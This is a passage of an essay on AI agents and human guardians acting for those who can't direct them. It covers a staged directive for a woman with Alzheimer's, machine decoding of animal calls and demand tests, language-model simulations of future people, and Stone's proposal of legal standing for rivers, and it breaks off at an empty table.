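An AI agent could still help by noticing signs of declining capacity. If a woman who is usually careful pays the same invoice three times, it can suggest that she see her doctor. It should not certify her incapacity, because it would then be deciding when its own power to act for her begins.

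### A directive for Ines

Ines is 68, lives in Bristol and has early Alzheimer's. She wants an AI agent to help with her money and care for as long as possible. Her niece Carla holds her lasting powers of attorney, and a retired colleague, Mr Osei, has agreed to act as an independent check. The lasting powers should expressly allow Carla to use the agent, because attorneys can't normally let someone else make their decisions for them. Her directive sets out what the agent may do at each stage.

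| Stage | What starts it | Money | Care |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ines instructs | Her signature | Prepares payments, which Ines approves | Keeps her diary and records her wishes in her own words |
| Ines and Carla share | Ines asks for it | Pays regular bills up to £600 a month; Ines approves the rest, with Carla's help | Books appointments that Ines has agreed to |
| Carla instructs | A doctor examines Ines and certifies that she can't make this kind of decision, and Mr Osei confirms that she had help to try | Pays bills and care fees up to £2,500 a month; Carla approves the rest | Arranges carers and gives doctors her recorded wishes |
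| Off limits at every stage | | Selling her home, borrowing, making gifts | Consenting to treatment, refusing it or moving her |

The doctor certifies money and care separately, so Carla might run the bank account while Ines still chooses her carers.

**Present objections.** If Ines objects, in words or by an action such as pushing a carer away, the agent pauses, tells Carla the same day and keeps to whichever course Carla can still reverse. If Ines holds on to the door frame on the day she is due to move into a care home, the agent delays the move. If she wants to send £9,000 to a man she met online, the agent leaves the money in her account, because Carla can send it later but probably couldn't get it back. Carla has three days to decide and must write down her reasons. If Ines makes the same objection on three separate days, Mr Osei visits her to find out what matters to her about it.

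While she is competent, Ines should also say which of her present values Carla should follow even if Ines later changes her mind. Ines has been a vegetarian for forty years. If she asks for bacon in 2031, Carla will need to know whether Ines would have been horrified or would have wanted her later self to have it.

The rule works least well for life-saving treatment. If Ines has validly refused antibiotics in advance but now asks for them, the agent tells the doctors both facts, and they decide whether the refusal still binds them. Treating her while they decide keeps her alive, but it could give her years in a condition she dreaded. If she wants her refusal to prevail even if she later seems happy, she should write that into the refusal itself and discuss it with her doctor.

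Ines reviews the directive every March, and also after a new diagnosis, a hospital stay or a change of AI model. At each review, she answers five new questions about money and care before seeing the agent's answers. If the agent gets more than one wrong, she corrects its record and tests it again before letting it keep any power to spend. One of Sim and colleagues' participants similarly said that her confidence would depend on how recently she had tested the agent.

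Once Carla is instructing the agent, she and Mr Osei hold the review every six months. Sim and colleagues recommend specifying what may change an agent's record and who may supply it. Under this directive, nobody may rewrite the wishes Ines recorded while competent. The agent keeps her later reactions in a separate log, so Carla can compare what Ines once wanted with what seems to please or distress her now.

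**Restoration on recovery.** Suppose Ines breaks her hip and is delirious after the operation. A doctor certifies that she can't manage her money, and Carla takes over. Ten days later, Ines is lucid again. One doctor's note restores her control the same day, without Mr Osei's confirmation, although the £600 limit on the agent's own payments stays in place for a month. The agent gives her a list of everything it did while she was ill, and she can cancel any standing payment or booking that Carla made. If nobody has requested a new assessment within 30 days of the certificate, the agent asks the doctor for one, so that Ines doesn't remain without control because nobody checked whether she had recovered.

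## Finding out what an animal wants

Ines could record her wishes while she was still able to express them, but a pig never can, so an AI representative for pigs has to infer what they want from their sounds and actions. Researchers now use machine learning to decode animal calls, and the press often describes the results as translation. A representative can currently learn more from much older experiments that let an animal choose between things or work for them.

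### How machines learn from animal sounds

The work starts with recordings, preferably ones that show which animal made each sound. In Sarasota Bay, Florida, Laela Sayigh's team attaches underwater microphones to the foreheads of bottlenose dolphins during brief health checks (Pilcher, 2026, *We're now close to cracking the secret language of animals*). The team has logged more than 250 signature whistles, which dolphins use much as people use names.

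Most recordings are messier. Several birds may sing at once, and a recording doesn't show which bird made which sound. Software can split overlapping calls into separate tracks. *BEANS-Next and ROOTS* (Plachouras, Robinson and colleagues, 2026) mixes such tracks into artificial scenes and labels the caller of each sound, so that a model can be trained on scenes with known answers.

Few recordings come with labels, so many models learn without them. In self-supervised learning, the software typically hides part of a recording and the model predicts the missing part from the rest. To predict well, it has to learn regularities in the sounds. Researchers can then group the calls the model represents as similar.

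Researchers still have to link each group of calls to events. Yossi Yovel's team at Tel Aviv University filmed 22 Egyptian fruit bats and recorded their calls for months. According to Scientific American, the video let the team match calls to the caller, the bat it was addressing, the situation and what happened next. A model trained on the calls could then tell which of four kinds of squabble a call came from. It was right about 61% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing.

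Finally, researchers play recorded calls to the animals and watch how they respond. Sky News Arabia's *هل يفهم الذكاء الاصطناعي لغة الحيوانات؟* describes an experiment in which African elephants responded more strongly to calls originally addressed to them than to calls addressed to other elephants. This is good evidence that the calls contain something like a name.

### What the main projects have shown

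Project CETI, an international team of biologists, linguists and engineers, studies sperm whales, which exchange short patterns of clicks called codas. The team found that rhythm, tempo and extra clicks combine in many ways, and described the result as a phonetic alphabet. *Dual-Channel Contrastive Encoding of Sperm Whale Coda* (2026) also describes vowel-like frequency patterns inside each click. But according to Sky News Arabia, the CETI researchers say they don't yet know what the whales are saying. ynet's *ה-AI מתחיל לפענח את שפת החיות. ומה שהוא מגלה מפתיע* (2026) reports on newer studies of calls during births, when the females dived together and lifted the newborn calf to the surface to breathe. These studies link a style of calling to births but don't show what any coda means.

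Patterns in recordings can also come from the equipment. *Structure Across Voices* (2026) compared four collections of vocal recordings and found that ordinary sound measurements partly confirmed the patterns its models had detected. But those patterns could have come from differences between the animals or from differences in how people had recorded them.

Google built the AI model DolphinGemma with the Wild Dolphin Project and Georgia Tech. It predicts the next sound in a sequence of dolphin calls and can generate new ones, much as a phone keyboard suggests the next word without understanding the message. The partners don't claim to have a translator, according to Sky News Arabia. They hope to link the sounds to behaviour and eventually build a small vocabulary that people and dolphins share.

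The Earth Species Project, a non-profit, built NatureLM-audio, which answers typed questions about a recording. *NatureLM-audio* (2024) reported that it could classify some species missing from its training data. In October 2026 Plachouras and colleagues, most of whom work for the non-profit, published broader tests. The newer version named the right species in 57% of a set of bird recordings, compared with about 1% or less for two general-purpose audio models. But it was right only 58.8% of the time about whether a recording contained an alarm call, and only 33.7% of the time about behaviour, which was worse than both general models. Extra training raised these scores to 69.9% and 87.1%. People wrote the labels in the answer key, so even a perfect score would only show that the model's answers match those of human observers.

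The Coller-Dolittle Prize, worth $100,000 a year, rewards research towards two-way communication with animals. Entrants must use non-invasive methods and the animal's own signals, in more than one context, and show a measurable response. About half the whistles of free-swimming dolphins are not signature whistles. Sayigh's team, which won in 2025, found 20 types of non-signature whistle that several dolphins share. The Jeremy Coller Foundation's *Researchers Awarded $100,000 for Identifying First Evidence of Possible Language-like Communication* (2025) said that these whistles "could function like words", which is still a hypothesis.

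The 2026 winner, Julie Elie, has the strongest result so far, because she tested her classification of calls on the animals themselves. Her team at Berkeley had sorted zebra finch calls into 11 types, such as hunger and aggression. The prize's funder, the Jeremy Coller Foundation, describes the experiment in *Scientists win US$100,000 in 2026 Coller Dolittle prize* (2026). Finches pressed a button to hear a call, and each day only one type of call earned seeds. The birds learned to wait through that type and interrupt the others. They sometimes confused long-distance and short-distance contact calls, which sound very different but have related uses. They never confused short contact calls with short alarm calls, which sound alike.

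Frédéric Theunissen, whose laboratory ran the study, told Sanders, a writer for Berkeley, that it shows "indirectly" that the birds understand what they are saying. A more cautious reading is that finches group calls by the situations in which they hear them. On either reading, we can't learn what a finch would like to eat from the fact that it recognises a hunger call.

Researchers in Spain recently used a model to classify more than 127,000 crow calls and found that most of the birds' communication consists of quiet, short-range murmurs, according to ynet. *AI-powered playbacks engage in flexible vocal interactions with zebra finches* (2026) describes ZF-AIM, a model that exchanges calls with live finches in real time. The finches' calls had key features of those in natural exchanges. Tests with parts of the model disabled showed that well-timed calls were enough to keep the birds responding.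 A model can therefore keep up an exchange with a bird without anyone knowing what the calls mean.

### The Doctor Dolittle challenge

Yovel, who chairs the prize's scientific panel, is also a prominent sceptic. *AI and the Doctor Dolittle challenge* (Yovel and Rechavi, 2023) describes three obstacles to talking with animals. First, a model can generate new calls, but people can't easily tell what context the calls belong to, and they interpret them through human senses. Second, a model that extracts context without labels may pick up spurious correlations, so researchers must test its output by measuring the animals' responses. Third, animals mostly communicate about a few matters, such as danger and courtship.

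Yovel and colleagues tested part of this argument on toddlers who could not yet talk. Xinhua's *AI can recognize animal sound patterns but may miss their meaning* (2026) explains that the toddlers made sounds to express distress, call a parent or ask for food, so the researchers partly knew what each sound was for. Two neural networks grouped the sounds better than a traditional acoustic method, but still put different messages together and separated similar ones. The networks also missed the growing urgency in a series of calls, according to the Israeli science site Hayadan's *היי עטלף, מה אמרת הרגע?* (2026). The sample was small, and the study doesn't show that decoding will always fail. In a talk, *From Cacophony to Communication* (2026), Yovel concluded more generally that physically similar sounds may not seem similar to the animal that hears them.

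Supporters of decoding have several replies. Katie Zacarian of the Earth Species Project told Nautilus that its technology is an "assistive tool", like a microscope, and will not become a universal translator. According to the University of St Andrews' *The code breakers*, Christian Rutz and colleagues argued in *Science* in 2023 that machine learning had brought decoding within reach and could help conservation. Jeremy Coller, who funds the prize, is convinced that researchers will decode animal communication by 2030, but his only evidence is the pace of AI progress.

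Elie's experiment answers the second objection for one species better than any forecast, because the birds themselves confirmed the categories. It also supports Yovel, since the birds' mistakes depended more on how calls are used than on how they sound. The third objection matters most for a representative, and more data may not remove it. A cow may call for her calf or out of fear, but she probably has no call to express which bedding she would like next winter.

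### Choice, effort and distress

A choice test can show which bedding an animal prefers without using language. The experimenter gives the animal two options, lets it try both, and records where it goes or how long it stays. Such tests have shown experts to be wrong. In 1965 a British government committee advised against fine hexagonal wire as flooring for hens' cages and recommended a heavier mesh. When Hughes and Black let hens choose in 1973, the birds preferred the fine wire to the heavier mesh.

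A hen that prefers one floor to another may still dislike both, or hardly care which it gets. A demand test measures how much an animal wants something by making it harder to reach. In 2001 Mason, Cooper and Clarebrough put weights on the doors that farmed mink had to push to reach various rewards. The mink worked hardest to reach a pool of water. Locking the mink out of the pool for a day raised their stress hormone levels about as much as going without food did.

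People can observe signs of distress without running an experiment. Since 2010 researchers have scored pain in mice from narrowed eyes, bulging cheeks and ear position, and others have made similar scales for horses and sheep. Machine learning works well for this because the question is simple. In 2022 Briefer and colleagues used 7,414 calls from 411 pigs to train a model to distinguish calls made in bad situations, such as castration, from calls made in good ones, such as suckling, with about 92% accuracy. *Embryonic Exposure to VPA Influences Chick Vocalisations* (2026) also treats measurable features of chicks' calls as possible indicators of welfare. A farmer can learn from a distress call that something is wrong, but not what the animal would prefer, and some prey animals hide pain.

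### A demand test with numbers

Suppose a pig farmer can afford either straw or hanging chains for her pigs to play with. In this invented test, six pigs take turns pressing a panel with their snouts. After a set number of presses, a pig gets a portion of food or two minutes in a pen containing straw, a chain or nothing. The number of presses required rises every few days. The table shows the average number of rewards each pig earned per day.

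| Reward | 5 presses each | 10 presses | 20 presses | 40 presses | Elasticity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Food | 30 | 28 | 26 | 24 | −0.11 |
| Straw | 20 | 15 | 12 | 9 | −0.38 |
| Chain | 14 | 8 | 4 | 2 | −0.94 |
| Empty pen | 12 | 5 | 2 | 1 | −1.20 |

Elasticity measures how quickly demand falls as the price rises. Here it is the logarithm of the change in rewards divided by the logarithm of the change in price. For straw, that is ln(9/20) ÷ ln(40/5) = −0.80 ÷ 2.08 = −0.38. Each time the price doubles, visits to the straw fall by about 23%, visits to the chain by about 48%, and portions of food by only 7%.

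Total work shows the same pattern. As the number of presses required each time rises from 5 to 40, a pig goes from 100 presses a day to 360 for straw, but only from 70 to 80 for the chain. The pig presses only a little more for the chain than for an empty pen, which it enters just to get out of its own pen for a while. On these figures, the farmer should buy straw.

The result depends on choices the experimenter makes. If each visit lasted ten minutes, the pigs might need fewer visits, and the elasticity could change. A pig tested alone may want company more than straw. Pigs will also work for food that makes them fat, so their demand for something doesn't show that it is good for them. The test ranks only the options the experimenter offers. If the farmer pays for the test and excludes outdoor access, nobody will learn how hard the pigs would have worked for it. The representative should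 therefore report which options the pigs had, and say that they worked harder for straw, not that they asked for it.

### Could an animal direct an AI?

To direct an AI agent, an animal would have to express a preference, understand that the agent acts on its signals, and correct the agent's mistakes.

| Step | Species with evidence | What is still missing |
|---|---|---|
| Give a signal | Pigs, mice, bats, dolphins, finches and many others | The signal may be a reaction that the animal doesn't aim at anyone |
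| State a preference among options | Hens, pigs and mink, by choosing or working; horses, with symbols | Evidence about options the animal has never tried |
| Understand that someone acts on the signal | Bonobos, to some extent, with people | Good evidence for any species with software |
| Correct the one who acts | Orangutans and a grey parrot, with people | Corrections of anything beyond the immediate result |

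Horses come closest to giving an instruction about their own care. In 2016 a Norwegian team led by Cecilie Mejdell taught 23 horses to touch one of three boards that meant "blanket on", "blanket off" and "no change". The horses tended to ask for a blanket when it was cold and wet, and to go without in good weather. A horse could learn this by associating each board with its result, without realizing that the trainer understood a request.

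Dogs' use of buttons for words such as "outside" is weaker evidence. Federico Rossano's team at the University of California San Diego found that many dogs respond appropriately to such words, whether their owner or a stranger presses the button. Pilcher reports that critics say this doesn't show what the words mean to the dog. The study also tested how dogs respond to words, not what they intend when they press the buttons themselves. Anyone who sells an AI that turns presses or barks into sentences should first put it through the message-passing test.

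The best evidence for the third step comes from apes. *“AI” for Deciphering Animal Communication* (Deshusses, 2026) reports that the bonobo Kanzi, who died in 2025, learned several hundred symbols on a keyboard, the first of them by watching people train his mother. In an experiment published in 2025, Kanzi and two other bonobos pointed to hidden food more often, and faster, when their human partner had not seen where it was. They seem to have adjusted their signals to what the partner knew.

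Some animals can also correct a person. In a 2007 study by Cartmill and Byrne, orangutans that received only part of the treat they wanted repeated their gestures, while those that received the wrong food tried different gestures. When Alex, a grey parrot trained by Irene Pepperberg, asked for a banana and got a nut, he would refuse it and ask again.

No animal is known to combine these abilities well enough to direct an AI agent. Alex could reject a nut that was in front of him, but he could not have noticed that an agent had missed a grant deadline or hired a careless vet, so he could not have told it to do better. People therefore still have to set the agent's goals.

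An animal can still control particular outcomes. A farm could let cows switch on a brush or open a gate to pasture, and an AI could record what they choose in different weather and alert a person if the pattern changes. That record would give the person instructing the AI better evidence of what the cows want than a translation of their calls would. It could also support a legal claim, but only if someone has standing to bring one.

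### Hunting, farming and tourism

People can use the same knowledge against animals. Hunters already lure birds with recorded calls, and a generative model could make more convincing ones. ynet mentions that whalers once used sonar. It also reports scientists' warnings that talking to animals without fully understanding the context could confuse and frighten them or disrupt whole ecosystems. Plachouras and colleagues warn that someone could misuse better detection of endangered species by combining it with location data. They left endangered species out of the recordings they took from Xeno-canto, a public sound archive, but say that this only partly reduces the risk.

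Software that detects distress in pigs' calls could help a farmer find a sick pig early. It could also help the farmer fit as many pigs in each pen as possible while keeping alarms below a chosen threshold, or quiet the pigs with recorded calls while leaving them just as crowded. A tour operator who could imitate a mother dolphin's signature whistle might use it to draw her calf to a boat.

Some laws already cover the simplest cases. The European Union's Birds Directive lists tape recorders among prohibited hunting methods, and American federal rules ban using recorded calls to hunt most migratory game birds. Neither rule applies to tour boats or pig sheds. Rutz and colleagues called for best-practice guidelines and legislation, and New York University's More-Than-Human Life programme has worked with Project CETI on voluntary guidelines for researchers.

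Whoever appoints a representative can set limits without waiting for new laws. The appointer can forbid it to play calls to wild animals unless an independent ethics committee has approved the experiment and set a point at which it must stop. The representative should also keep the exact locations of rare animals out of anything it publishes. On a farm, the contract should bar the owner from using the welfare data to justify putting more animals in each pen.

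## Estimating what future people would want

People who will be born in 2090 can't show us what they prefer, even in the way a cow can by walking through one gate rather than another. What we do now will also affect who they are and what they like. An AI representative can only estimate what they would want, so it should pursue goals that would still make sense if the estimate were badly wrong.

### Who lives depends on what we choose

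In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the British philosopher Derek Parfit described the non-identity problem. Each of us grew from one particular egg and sperm, so if our parents had conceived a month later, they would have had a different child. Large policies affect who meets whom and when couples conceive. Parfit asked how many of his readers could claim they would have been born even if nobody had invented railways or cars.

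Suppose a farming district draws its water from an aquifer that takes thousands of years to refill. The council lets everyone pump freely, so new farms open and families move in. In 2120 the wells run dry, and life becomes hard, though still worth living. But almost none of the residents would have existed if the council had limited pumping a century earlier. The water would have gone to other people instead, so it is difficult to say whom the council harmed.

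Most people still think that the council did something wrong, but philosophers disagree about why. Parfit suggested that if the same number of people will live either way, the outcome in which they have worse lives is worse. That counts against the pumping even if it harms no particular person. But new farms would probably change how many people live, and Parfit never found a principle for such cases that satisfied him. James Woodward argued instead that an act can violate people's rights even if it leaves them no worse off. On his view, the residents of 2120 could complain about their dry wells even though they owe their existence to the same policy. A sceptic could reply that someone who is glad to be alive has little reason to regret the policy that made her life possible.

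A representative doesn't have to settle this debate, but it should not claim that a policy will leave particular future people worse off than they would otherwise have been. It can speak for whoever lives in the district in 2120, just as a fire regulation protects whoever is in the building.

### Preferences, needs and options

The representative could aim at what those residents will prefer. This respects their own tastes, but present choices shape those tastes. Children who grow up beside a dry riverbed may never miss the river, so a representative that predicted their preferences correctly might report that draining it did no harm. A government could also satisfy future preferences by teaching children to want less.

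Basic needs are easier to predict than tastes or values. Almost anyone alive in 2120 will need clean water, food and protection from extreme heat. In 1987 the Brundtland Commission, a UN body, defined sustainable development in terms of needs, as meeting those of the present without compromising the ability of future generations to meet their own. However, needs only set a minimum, so a council can't use them to decide whether to keep its theatre or its football ground.

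A third target is to keep options open, so that future people can act on preferences nobody predicted. Suppose the district could earn €6 million by pumping out one part of the aquifer now. There is a 30% chance that people in 2070 will need that water for drinking, which would make it worth €16 million to them. Otherwise they can use it for irrigation worth €4 million. (All sums are in today's money.) If the council permanently reserves the water for drinking, it is worth 0.3 × €16 million, or €4.8 million. If the council reserves it for irrigation, it is worth €4 million. Both are worse than pumping now. But if the council leaves the choice to the people of 2070, who will know what they need, the water is worth 0.3 × €16 million + 0.7 × €4 million, or €7.6 million.

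In this case, the farmers pay for that flexibility by giving up €6 million. No policy can keep every option open. For example, a district that limits pumping may lose the school that the new families would have filled. A sensible order is to protect basic needs first, then avoid irreversible losses, and use predicted preferences only where those two leave the decision open.

### How a language model speaks for absent people

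A language model can produce an answer for anyone its user describes. The simplest method is the persona prompt, in which the user writes a short profile, such as "a 34-year-old nurse in Busan who votes for the opposition", and asks the model to answer as that person.

Kim and Lee (2023), in *AI-Augmented Surveys*, trained a survey-conditioned model on the answers that 68,846 Americans gave to 3,699 questions in the General Social Survey between 1972 and 2021. The model represents the question, the respondent and the year as separate lists of numbers, then combines them to estimate the chance that this person would agree in that year.

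Developers can also fine-tune a model on what individuals have written, or have an agent interview someone before it speaks for her.

All these methods need data about a real person, such as survey answers, writing or interviews. An unborn person has provided none, and any profile of her is invented. Kim and Lee's results suggest how much this matters. Their accuracy measure is the chance that the model scores a random person who agreed above a random person who didn't, so guessing would score 0.5. The score for predicting missing years fell from 0.857 to 0.720 when they scrambled the information about respondents, but only to 0.849 when they scrambled the survey year. The model relied on what each person had said about other matters and hardly at all on the date, but a date is almost all that anyone knows about a person born in 2090.

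### Accuracy with living people

Researchers can check simulations of living people. In *Language Agents as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making*, Jarrett, Pîslar and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models on 1,662 online discussions among 2,290 people in Britain. In each discussion, three to five people wrote their opinions on a political question, and an AI mediator drafted a statement that they might all accept. Each person criticised the draft, then the mediator revised it. A fine-tuned model acting as a person's digital representative wrote only the criticism, after reading that person's opinion.

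Jarrett and colleagues consider a representative good if the group's members would value the outcome as much as the one they would have reached themselves. Even when fine-tuned models replaced everyone's criticism, estimated approval of the final statement fell little or not at all, whereas it fell clearly with models that had not been fine-tuned. But these estimates came from another AI model, not from the participants. A representative can also score well on this measure because it is ignored. The mediator tended to disregard unusual criticisms, and a mediator trained on present opinions might well treat a view from 2090 as unusual.

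Persona prompts did much worse when tested against national surveys. *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (Jang, Min and colleagues, 2026) asked 640 Korean personas eight policy questions with two possible answers each. The share of personas choosing an answer differed from the share of real Koreans by 31 percentage points on average. For example, all the personas chose flexible work for parents over higher parental-leave benefits, but only 61% of people did. Guessing an even split on every question would have been off by only about nine points, because public opinion was fairly evenly divided.

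Giving a model more detail did not solve the problem. The average gap was 41 points without any persona and 30 with sex, age, education and region added, but with a full life story it was still 31. When one group in the survey favoured a position more than another, the personas got the direction right in 49 of 110 comparisons and wrong in 51. The personas were also too alike. In a version with the surveys' original answer options, two personas of the same sex, age group, education and region picked the same first and second choices 46% to 47% of the time, compared with 4% to 8% for two real people.

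Jang and colleagues then simulated a 2017 South Korean citizens' panel on whether to resume building two nuclear reactors, Shin-Kori 5 and 6. Panel members answered a survey, studied the arguments, met for three days and answered again. The researchers built 498 agents from real survey respondents' records of age, sex, province, occupation and party. The agents read short summaries of both sides' arguments and debated in groups of six. The table shows the percentage who wanted to resume construction, among those who chose a side.

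| | At the start | After information | After discussion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real panel | 57.0 | 59.3 | 59.2 |
| Agents using GPT-6-sol | 47.0 | 41.0 | 44.2 |
| Lowest and highest of six models | 28.7 to 89.0 | 34.0 to 63.3 | 30.6 to 49.1 |

The panel recommended resuming construction, but all six simulations ended with a majority for stopping. All six models named the real result correctly when Jang and colleagues asked them directly, without personas, so missing knowledge doesn't explain the error. The debate also seems to have mattered little, because agents that saw only their own earlier statements ended up with similar majorities. The comparison is somewhat unfair because the real panel also heard experts and could question them, but that doesn't explain why most of the models were already wrong at the start.

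Agents do better if a living person briefs them. In *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents* (Anthis, Burke and colleagues, 2026), 746 Americans each helped divide a budget among AI safety priorities in three ways: joining a discussion with AI agents, sending an agent that had interviewed them, and giving an interview to a single AI that wrote the policy alone. Asked to compare the three, they rated their satisfaction at 7.6, 6.9 and 6.1 out of 10, respectively. On that scale, sending an agent closed only a little over half of the satisfaction gap between the single AI and taking part directly. On longer questionnaires, it closed 68% of the satisfaction gap and 82% of the gap in perceived fairness.

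Participants generally agreed that their agents had represented them accurately, though one complained that hers "was steamrolled". A future person can't make that complaint, and simulated people seem unlikely to make it for her. In 1,000 earlier discussions where every participant was simulated, the personas accepted written policies so readily that every discussion ended at the earliest possible round. Anthis and colleagues also found that agents gained influence over a budget if their instructions told them to write more or cooperate less. Whoever writes the instructions for a simulated citizen of 2090 can therefore affect how much influence she has.

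### Testing forecasts on the past

Nobody can ask people in 2090 whether a forecast was right, but researchers can run a backtest, which applies the same method to a period whose outcome they already know:

1. Choose survey questions that pollsters asked in the same words decades apart. Include some on which opinion hardly moved or later turned back.
2. Train a model only on texts from before a cutoff, such as 1996, and ask it about later events to check that none have leaked in.
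3. Have it forecast the share of people who will agree in later years, with a range.
4. Compare its forecasts with the real answers and with two simple rules, one that opinion stays the same and one that the recent trend continues.

American opinion on same-sex marriage shows how wrong an estimate of future views can be. In 1996, 27% of Americans told the polling company Gallup that the law should recognise such marriages. In recent years, about 70% have. A representative in 1996 that assumed opinion would not change would have been wrong by about 43 points. If it had expected support to rise by 20 points, it would still have told Congress that most future Americans would not support same-sex marriage.

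Trends in public opinion can also reverse, so it would be a mistake to assume they will continue. In Gallup's polls, support for the death penalty for murder rose from 42% in 1966 to 80% in 1994, but has since fallen to just over 50%.

Existing research covers only parts of this test. Kim and Lee's model scored 0.852 at predicting answers to questions that appeared in its training data only for earlier years. But that data also included the same respondents' answers to other questions from the later year, so the model was filling gaps in a survey rather than forecasting. It scored 0.701 on questions that were not in its training data for any year.

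Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *ProgressGym*, built 18 models to represent the values of nine centuries and tested whether algorithms could anticipate the values of later centuries. Extrapolating from past changes worked best in some cases, and just following current values worked best in others. Qiu and colleagues call these results exploratory and far from conclusive. They made the historical models by further training Llama 3, a modern model, on old texts, so even the 13th-century model had already been trained on text about the abolition of slavery.

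### Models that have read only old texts

A proper backtest requires a model trained on nothing written after the cutoff. Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues point out in *Time Machine Experiments* (2026) that telling a modern model to ignore later events does not reliably work. Several teams have therefore trained models from scratch. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) lists some with cutoffs from 1875 to 1930, and each predicted text from after its cutoff less well than earlier text. The largest, Talkie, has 13 billion parameters and was trained on English texts published before 1930.

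Before such a model can forecast later attitudes, it has to represent its own period well. *Chronologic* (Underwood, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 866 questions based on 187 texts from 1831 to 1930. In the hardest tasks, a model had to write a passage as someone from the period might have, such as an Indian historian in 1922. Genuine passages score about 90 on the paper's scale, while the best modern model scored 71.7 and Talkie scored 32.9. Talkie did, however, do better than other open models at recognising which passages were likely for the period.

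The modern models tended to exaggerate whatever makes the period different from ours. They put too many "thees" and "thous" into dialogue and sometimes made women absurdly pious. A simulated citizen of 2090 could be exaggerated in the same way, and we have no texts from 2090 to check it against. Underwood and colleagues add that published writing mostly records the experience of elites, so even a model that imitated it perfectly would not represent people picked at random from the streets of 1850.

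Old texts also contain old prejudices. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026) reports that a model trained only on Polish texts from before 1918 produced a stock antisemitic figure of the time when prompted with a phrase about Jews in Galicia. Current models have presumably absorbed prejudices that we don't yet recognise, and could attribute these to people in 2090 who would be appalled by them.

Researchers could already run a small backtest with Talkie. In 1936 Gallup asked Americans whether they approved of a married woman earning money if her husband could support her. Fewer than one in five approved, but by the 1990s about four in five did. Yakura and colleagues asked Talkie a version of this question, but did not ask it to forecast the change because they were studying how people today respond to the views it expresses.

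Passing such a test would be encouraging but not enough for the farming district, because history only shows how attitudes developed after the choices people actually made. The district's representative has to compare the people who would live there if the council limits pumping with the different people who would live there if it doesn't.

### Human stand-ins in Japan

Future Design, a research programme led by the economist Tatsuyoshi Saijo, asks living people to play the part of future people. In a laboratory experiment published in 2017, Saijo and colleagues had groups of three choose between taking more money and leaving more for the groups after them. In ordinary groups, 28% of participants chose the sustainable option, compared with 60% in groups where one member had the job of speaking for later groups.

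Yahaba, a town in northern Japan, tried the method on its own plans in 2015. Some residents argued as citizens of 2060 and others as themselves, and then the two groups negotiated. More than half of the measures they agreed on came from the 2060 group. When residents discussed the water supply, they at first wanted lower charges because the system was making a surplus. After thinking about the pipes that later residents would have to replace, they supported higher charges, and the town raised them by 6% in 2017.

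In a field experiment in Bangladesh, the role did little to change city dwellers' choices. They chose the sustainable option more often when they first imagined being the next group, said what they would want from the present one, and then decided as themselves.

Nobody yet knows whether people in 2060 will be grateful for Yahaba's choices. Residents who represent the future may treat the role as an instruction to be thrifty, and may guess future tastes no better than a language model does. The experiments measure whether present people choose differently, and the evidence for that effect is stronger for this method than for simulated future people. Yahaba's residents also had to pay the higher water charges they supported, whereas a language model bears none of the sacrifices it recommends.

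### What a simulated future person may be used for

A conversation with a simulated person can change minds whether or not the simulation is accurate. Yakura and colleagues had 240 people talk to either Talkie or a modern model. Before the conversation, both groups thought that people a century ago had cared more about being kind and honest than people do today. Those who talked to Talkie lowered their rating of people a century ago from 5.49 to 4.66 on a seven-point scale, while the other group's rating hardly changed. Yakura and colleagues say that talking to a model like Talkie does not establish what people of the period believed. A council that met a moving, articulate simulation of a girl from 2120 might be equally affected and have even less reason to believe it.

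Revel and Pénigaud (2025) argue in *AI-Facilitated Collective Judgements* that even living people have no collective will independent of how someone asks about it. They want AI summaries of public opinion to guide discussion, not to bind anyone. That limit should be at least as strict for people who can't correct the summary.

The district council can still use simulated residents to find arguments it has missed. One might live with dry wells, another in a district where cheap desalination has made the aquifer unimportant, and a third in a town that has emptied because the council limited pumping. Each should come with a list of the assumptions behind it, and a hydrologist should check the facts. The residents should disagree with one another, because a single spokesperson would make one guess look like a consensus. If the council wants someone to speak for the residents of 2120 at a meeting,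 it should ask local people to play the part and let them use the model for research. The AI Voice proposal would allow the model a larger role.

The representative should not say that 73% of people in 2120 oppose the pumping, because that would suggest they had been polled. It also should not consent to a loss or cast a vote based on a simulation. Even if all the simulated residents are happy with dry wells, the council should leave enough water for people to drink.

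## Appointing legal guardians for rivers, ecosystems and animals

If the council still lets the farms pump the aquifer dry, its opponents may have to go to court. A judge will usually first ask what the claimant has lost. A farmer whose well has failed can show a loss, but a hydrologist who is only distressed by the damage may have no standing, and the judge won't ask about harm to the aquifer itself.

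### Stone's proposal

In *Should Trees Have Standing?* (1972), the American law professor Christopher Stone proposed giving legal rights to rivers, forests and other natural objects. He pointed out that the law treated a stream differently from a company or a child in three ways. Nobody could sue in the stream's name, courts didn't count the harm to it, and no damages went towards repairing it.

In his example, a polluter does $10,000 of damage a year to a stream, but the landowners along it lose only $3,000. If stopping would cost the polluter $5,000, it will pay the landowners and carry on. Even if they win an injunction, they can agree not to enforce it in return for, say, $4,000. If a guardian could claim the full $10,000, and had to spend it on dredging and restocking the stream, stopping would cost the polluter less than paying.

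Stone took the idea of a guardian from the law on adults who have lost capacity. A group such as the Sierra Club, an American conservation organisation, would ask a court to appoint it as the stream's guardian. It could then inspect the land, monitor pollution, speak at hearings and sue in the stream's name. The court could remove it for a conflict of interest. No human beneficiary would be watching the guardian, so Stone suggested that the attorney general supervise it, as with charitable trusts. He also wanted a defeat in court to bind the stream, so that the same campaigners couldn't sue again under a new name.

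One objection is that nobody can know what a river needs. Stone replied that he could tell from dry blades and bald spots when his lawn needed water, better than an attorney general could tell whether "the United States" wanted to appeal a case. But a lawn is an easy example, because its owner has already decided that it should be a lawn. The guardian of a dammed river has to choose between the fish in the reservoir and the ones that lived there before the dam. Stone conceded in a footnote that such judgements become less certain as the natural object gets larger.

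The US Supreme Court had a chance to adopt his approach the same year, when the Sierra Club tried to stop Disney from building a ski resort in California's Mineral King Valley. The Court ruled that the club lacked standing. According to the Eco Jurisprudence Monitor, a database of ecological law, Justice Douglas cited Stone in a dissent arguing that the valley itself should be able to sue. The majority would still let a group sue if the resort would harm members who used the valley. American environmental groups have mostly sued on that basis since, so their cases still depend on finding an injured person.

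### Four designs

Several countries have gone further than the United States. Their arrangements differ in who chooses the guardian and in whether anyone else can sue.

| Design | Who appoints | Who speaks | Who pays | Who can sue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
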